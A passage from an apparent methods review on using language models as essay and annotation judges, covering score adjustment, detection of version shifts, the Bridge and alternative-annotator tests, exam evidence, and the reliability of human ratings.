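A judge with known faults may still be usable if its users can correct its scores and notice when they change. Sunkavalli tried several remedies on the data from the essay experiment, in exploratory tests added to the pre-registered plan. Most of these tests used only the Portuguese essays, whose human scores came from practice websites, so the general pattern is more certain than the exact figures.

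### Adjusting the scores

Score adjustment starts from anchor essays, which both people and the judge have scored. The simplest method takes the human average minus the judge average on the anchors and adds the result to every judge score. A linear adjustment also stretches or shrinks the scale. An equipercentile adjustment matches ranks, so an essay at the judge's 20th percentile gets the score at the 20th percentile of the human scores.

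Sunkavalli estimated each adjustment from 100 anchors, tested it on 400 other essays and repeated this 200 times. The last two columns below give the percentage of all essays for which the pass-or-fail decision of Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, differed from the human one at a pass mark of 600.

| Adjustment | Typical error, average of all judges (out of 1,000) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
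|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Constant | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The typical error is the root mean square error, and its square has two parts:

$$E^2 = (\bar h - \bar m)^2 + \left(s_h^2 + s_m^2 - 2\,r\,s_h s_m\right)$$

Adding a constant removes the first part, the gap between the averages. The second part depends on the standard deviations and the correlation $r$, and shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change $r$. Even the best linear adjustment leaves an error of $s_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The human scores had a standard deviation $s_h$ of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them averaged about .52, which gives an error of 154 points, matching the result for the linear adjustment. Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of 180 points. On average, the unadjusted judges did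 worse than that, and the adjusted ones only moderately better.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of the equipercentile method to overfitting, but the cause may instead be that the method gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human ones, which also enlarges the judge's errors. With a correlation of .52, the expected error is $180\sqrt{2(1-.52)}$, or about 176 points, however many anchors there are. The best-fitting straight line reduces the error by pulling scores towards the average, but the adjusted scores then have only about half the spread of the human ones, and very high or low scores become rare.

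A few anchors remove most of the error that a constant can correct. The typical error was 167 points with 10 anchors and 162 with 30. But a constant does not correct scale compression, which the judges showed on two of the four English tasks.

Correcting the scores with a constant reduced the share of essays misclassified at the pass mark from 57 to 26 percent. The equipercentile method misclassified slightly more, 28 percent, but wrong passes and wrong fails balanced, so the overall pass rate was right. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

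Some of the remaining errors may come from the human scores. If those scores had a reliability of .50 and the pass mark were at the average, a flawless judge would disagree with a quarter of the human decisions. The English essays provide a better check because they had two trained raters. On the first task, with the second rater as the standard and a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the first rater wrongly failed 4 percent of the essays. The unadjusted judges wrongly failed between 11 and 86 percent, with a median of 66. Adjusted judges would do better, but this comparison does not include them.

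### Noticing a change and re-estimating the adjustment

Any adjustment applies to only one version of a judge. To detect a new version's shift in severity, Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and compared the scores with a paired t-test. This test detected four of the five version shifts at least 86 percent of the time. The fifth, a 19-point shift between two Claude Opus versions, required about 100 essays.

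This kind of monitoring needs no new human scores, because it compares the judge's new scores with its old ones. At the experiment's average price per request, scoring 100 essays three times would cost little more than a dollar, so there is no good reason to stop at 20. Users need to save the old version's scores in advance, because the provider may withdraw that version. Monitoring kappa is less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the largest shift, of 133 points, only 77 percent of the time, and a change in kappa doesn't show how much stricter or more lenient the judge has become.

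Once users know the scores have shifted, they can estimate a separate constant for the new version. In Sunkavalli's simulation, doing so reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95 percent of runs.

A fixed set of essays can't reveal a change in the students or the questions. If next year's essays are on a topic that the judge scores more strictly, the old constant will be wrong even though the judge hasn't changed. Casabianca and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the fixed set when it no longer represents the people taking the test.

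Sunkavalli also tried to reduce halo by having six of the cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate request. On 125 essays, the median residual correlation between criteria fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Part of this drop may occur because separate requests give each score its own random error, whereas random leniency in a single response can raise all five scores together. The correlation would then fall even if the judge still based every score on the same general impression. Comparing the separate scores with several human raters' scores on each criterion would show whether this method improved accuracy.

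### Modelling the gap between people and a judge

A constant or a straight line can't correct a judge that orders cases differently from people. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* introduced a statistical model called Bridge that can do so, provided that measurable features of the responses explain the difference:

$$Z^{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \dots$$

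$Z^{\text{human}}$ is how much people prefer a response, each $X$ is a feature such as length, and each $\gamma$ is the extra credit or penalty the judge gives for that feature. Thresholds turn the preferences into scores, much as in the graded response model.

To fit Bridge, the analyst first estimates how likely the judge is to give each possible score, either from the language model's output probabilities or by running the judge many times (the researchers used 50 runs). The analyst then converts these probabilities into $Z^{\text{judge}}$ and finds the values of $\beta$, the $\gamma$s and the thresholds that best predict the human labels.

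In tests of six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on two collections of chatbot answers, Bridge consistently predicted human ratings better than the judges' raw output did. It used 20 to 320 human labels and no features. Without features, however, Bridge keeps the judge's ranking of the answers and is another way of adjusting the scale.

With features included, all six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did on both collections. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold text.

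The result for length may be partly an artefact, because the equation has no error term for the judge. Suppose people's preferences equal the true quality of the answers, which has a variance of 1 and correlates at .50 with length. The judge's score is that quality plus an unrelated error, also with a variance of 1, and the judge gives length no extra weight. A regression that predicts human preference from the judge's score and standardised length will still give length a weight of 0.29, because length carries information about quality that the noisy score lacks. An analyst using Bridge would wrongly conclude that the judge gives length too little weight. This artefact is less likely to explain the result for bold text, to which the judges gave more weight than people did.

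Bridge assumes that human raters and language-model judges measure the same construct, so it cannot test whether they do. Bridge also acknowledges that its estimates are less trustworthy when human and model ratings differ in a way that no listed feature captures.

### Testing whether a model can take a rater's place

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a test of whether a model may replace human annotators. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases. Suppose three teachers score explanations, and the analyst leaves out the first. The other two give the spoon explanation 6 and 7, the first teacher gives it 4, and the judge gives it 6. The judge's score is closer to the other two teachers' scores than the first teacher's is, so the judge wins this case. If the judge and the first teacher are equally close, both win.

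The judge beats the first teacher if its share of wins is significantly greater than the teacher's share minus a margin. The analyst repeats this test for each other teacher, corrects for the number of tests, and passes the judge if it beats at least half of the teachers.

The margin represents the savings from using a model. The researchers recommend 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. Given enough cases, a judge that wins 55 percent of them could therefore pass against experts who win 65 percent. A judge that passes is good enough for what it costs, but it may be noticeably worse than an expert.

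On nine of ten data sets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. All six, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. Results also varied within data sets. For images of skin lesions, models passed on features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

The test measures how well a judge agrees with the annotators, not whether it measures the construct. The researchers prove that the ideal judge under their test gives every case the annotators' majority label or average score, so a judge does better on the test by reproducing mistakes the annotators share.

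A judge can even do well by ignoring the cases. If scores and errors are normally distributed and a single teacher's reliability is below .50, a judge that gives every explanation the average score will win more often than the teacher it is compared with. Something similar may have happened on SummEval, where human scores cluster near the top. Mistral 7B's scores correlated at only .12 with human scores, but it had the highest average win rate of the six models (.62). GPT-4o had a correlation of .54 and a win rate of .48. The researchers attribute this mismatch partly to the unbalanced scores. Neither model passed the full test without scored examples.

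A newer test largely avoids this problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10 percent, so a human alpha of .60 may fall no lower than .56. A judge that gave every case the average score would cut alpha roughly in half, so it could pass only if human alpha were below about .17. Omar, Dror and colleagues recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least .20. Unlike the older test, the newer one does not require the same annotators to label every case.

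They tested 18 models on 20 data sets. Models passed in 35 percent of the model and data set combinations with one standard prompt, and in 47 percent with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 data sets. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, replacing a person with the model raised agreement. On one set of images that also had independent correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

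No model passed on the Measuring Hate Speech data, although earlier results showed that models and people rank those comments very similarly. A judge can fail this test because it uses the answer categories differently from people, even if it ranks the items much as they do. The test replaces only one of three raters with the model, so a pass doesn't show that the model can replace all three, which would leave no human labels to dilute its errors.

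### Evidence from working examinations

Some of the best evidence for replacing human raters comes from tests scored by trained raters. Casabianca and colleagues had an early version of GPT-4 score essays from three exams run by the testing company ETS, without giving it any scored examples. They compared it with e-rater, ETS's older scoring engine, which was trained on human scores. The table gives correlations with a second human rater.

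| Examination | Essays | First human rater | GPT-4 | Average of GPT-4 and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 275 | .90 | .85 | .87 |
| Praxis | 269 | .94 | .53 | .75 |
| TOEFL | 123 | .70 | .79 | .84 |

GPT-4 predicted the second rater's scores better than the first rater did on TOEFL, but it did far worse on Praxis. Newer models may do better, but the contrast shows that success on one examination doesn't justify replacing human raters on another. Casabianca and colleagues judged the evidence too weak for GPT-4 to score any of the three examinations on its own.

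*Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) reports much stronger agreement. It is the testing company LanguageCert's evaluation of its own product. LanguageCert trained the system on human scores, and it combines a small language model (BERT) with measures of vocabulary and grammar, so it is not a prompted LLM judge. The comparison covers 2,394 people who each completed two writing tasks, scored out of 32.

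The system's total scores correlated with the human totals at .87 on both tasks, and its averages were less than half a point lower. In a Rasch analysis, the system and human scores differed in severity by only 0.02 logits. The correlation was lowest for organisation and coherence, at about .75.

The system's scores also varied less than the human scores. On the first task, they had a standard deviation of 5.37, compared with 6.24 for the human scores, and none was above 28. This is normal for a system trained to minimize prediction error. With a correlation of .87, the best linear prediction of the human scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.43. But the narrower spread matters to the strongest writers, some of whom received the full 32 from human raters.

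About 1.5 percent of scripts had a gap between system and human scores large enough to trigger a review, compared with about 10 percent of scripts normally when two people mark them. Coniam and colleagues caution that the human scores they used were final scores, after averaging and any review. Averaging two markers' scores reduces random error, so if errors are normally distributed, a system only as accurate as a single marker would still lower the rate to about 6 percent. The rest of the difference could be due to the system's consistency, the reviews, or both.

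Casabianca and colleagues treat agreement as only one part of the validity argument, and for generative models they also want evidence that scores stay the same over time. The LanguageCert report provides evidence of agreement and Rasch fit, and the company plans in later phases to compare the system with several independent raters and to study fairness. The current evidence supports using the system alongside human markers, which is the use the report describes.

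### Whether human ratings deserve to be the standard

The two raters' scores on the Praxis essays correlated at .94, so they are a demanding standard for a judge. Human labels in AI development are often much less consistent. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied 6,312 ratings that 15 trained people gave to summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. The kappas between pairs of raters were only .31 to .50 across the four criteria, partly because most scores were near the top of the seven-point scale.

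Three raters were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to use the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a many-facet Rasch model that estimates each rater's severity and thresholds, then ranked the 19 sources by their corrected scores. This ranking differed noticeably from the one based on plain averages.

Severity probably did not cause most of this change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a severe rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source, because they could not estimate a single model that included the sources. Estimates from separate models are hard to compare because each model has its own zero point. Correcting human labels is most useful when different raters score different systems, and it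 works best with a single model that links them.

Such corrections can't remove mistakes that all the raters share. If every rater overlooks factual errors in fluent summaries, the corrected scores won't reflect those errors either, and a judge that detects them will appear to be wrong. Where facts can be checked independently, those checks should take priority over the human ratings.

Other questions may have no single correct score. People with different experiences can disagree about whether a comment is racist even when they all read it carefully. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* applies item response theory to such disagreement. Its model groups annotators with similar perspectives and gives each text a racism score for each group instead of one consensus label.

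A judge that matches the overall consensus may fit some demographic groups poorly. Omar and colleagues tested this on ratings of chatbot safety. Four models passed with annotators drawn from the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latinx annotators. A model can fail because a group supplies too little data, so these failures don't prove the three models were misaligned with that group. Omar and colleagues also propose a stricter test for studies of disagreement, in which a model fails if it makes the labels much more uniform than people do.

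Human ratings are a reasonable standard where trained raters agree closely for reasons that the rubric supports. Where raters disagree, researchers should first find out why. They should correct differences caused by severity or carelessness, but report consistent differences in perspective, because averaging those ratings can produce a score that no rater would have given.

### What each use requires

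How much evidence a judge needs depends on what people will do with its scores.

| Use | What has to match | Most important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases | Their order | Correlation with several raters, on cases as similar in quality as those to be ranked |
| Comparing averages | The average level in each group | Human scores for a random sample from every group |
| Applying a pass mark | Decisions near the mark | Rates of wrongful passes and fails, compared with those of a second human rater |
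| Giving diagnostic sub-scores | Differences between criteria | Several human raters' scores on each criterion |

When scores are used to rank cases, a judge's correlation with human scores matters a great deal, but its severity doesn't matter if the same version and prompt score every case and the judge is equally strict with all groups. If scores are normally distributed and the correlation is .87, the judge and the human rater put about 84 percent of randomly chosen pairs in the same order. At .52, they agree on 67 percent of pairs, and on fewer when the cases are similar in quality.

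When scores are averaged, the judge's errors on individual cases largely cancel out, but its offset does not. People have to score a random sample to estimate that offset, and a weak judge then adds little precision to their scores. On the Portuguese essays, averaging 100 human scores alone would give a standard error of about 18 points. Combining them with a judge's scores for a very large number of essays would reduce it only to about 15, the same improvement as adding about 37 human scores. If the judge's scores had a correlation of .87 with the human scores, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about 400 human scores alone. Comparing two schools or two AI models also requires evidence that the judge's offset is the same for both.

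Pass marks require a more accurate judge, because errors on individual cases affect people directly. A common safeguard is to have people review the cases near the mark, but this is practical only if the judge is accurate enough that few cases fall there. With the linear adjustment on the Portuguese essays and a pass mark at the average, about 90 percent of essays would be within one typical error of the mark, so people would have to read nearly all of them. The pass mark also needs checking whenever the judge's version changes, since even a small shift in its scores can change many results.

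Diagnostic sub-scores need the strongest human reference, because differences between criteria are less reliable than the scores themselves. If two sub-scores each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .70, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{.80-.70}{1-.70} = .33$$

A single teacher's judgment that a student is better at accuracy than at clarity is then mostly noise, so failing to reproduce it is weak evidence against a model judge. Several teachers should score each criterion independently, and the model judge should reproduce the differences between the criteria's average scores. If it can't, reporting only the total is safer, because a student might otherwise spend time on a weakness that is only a scoring error.
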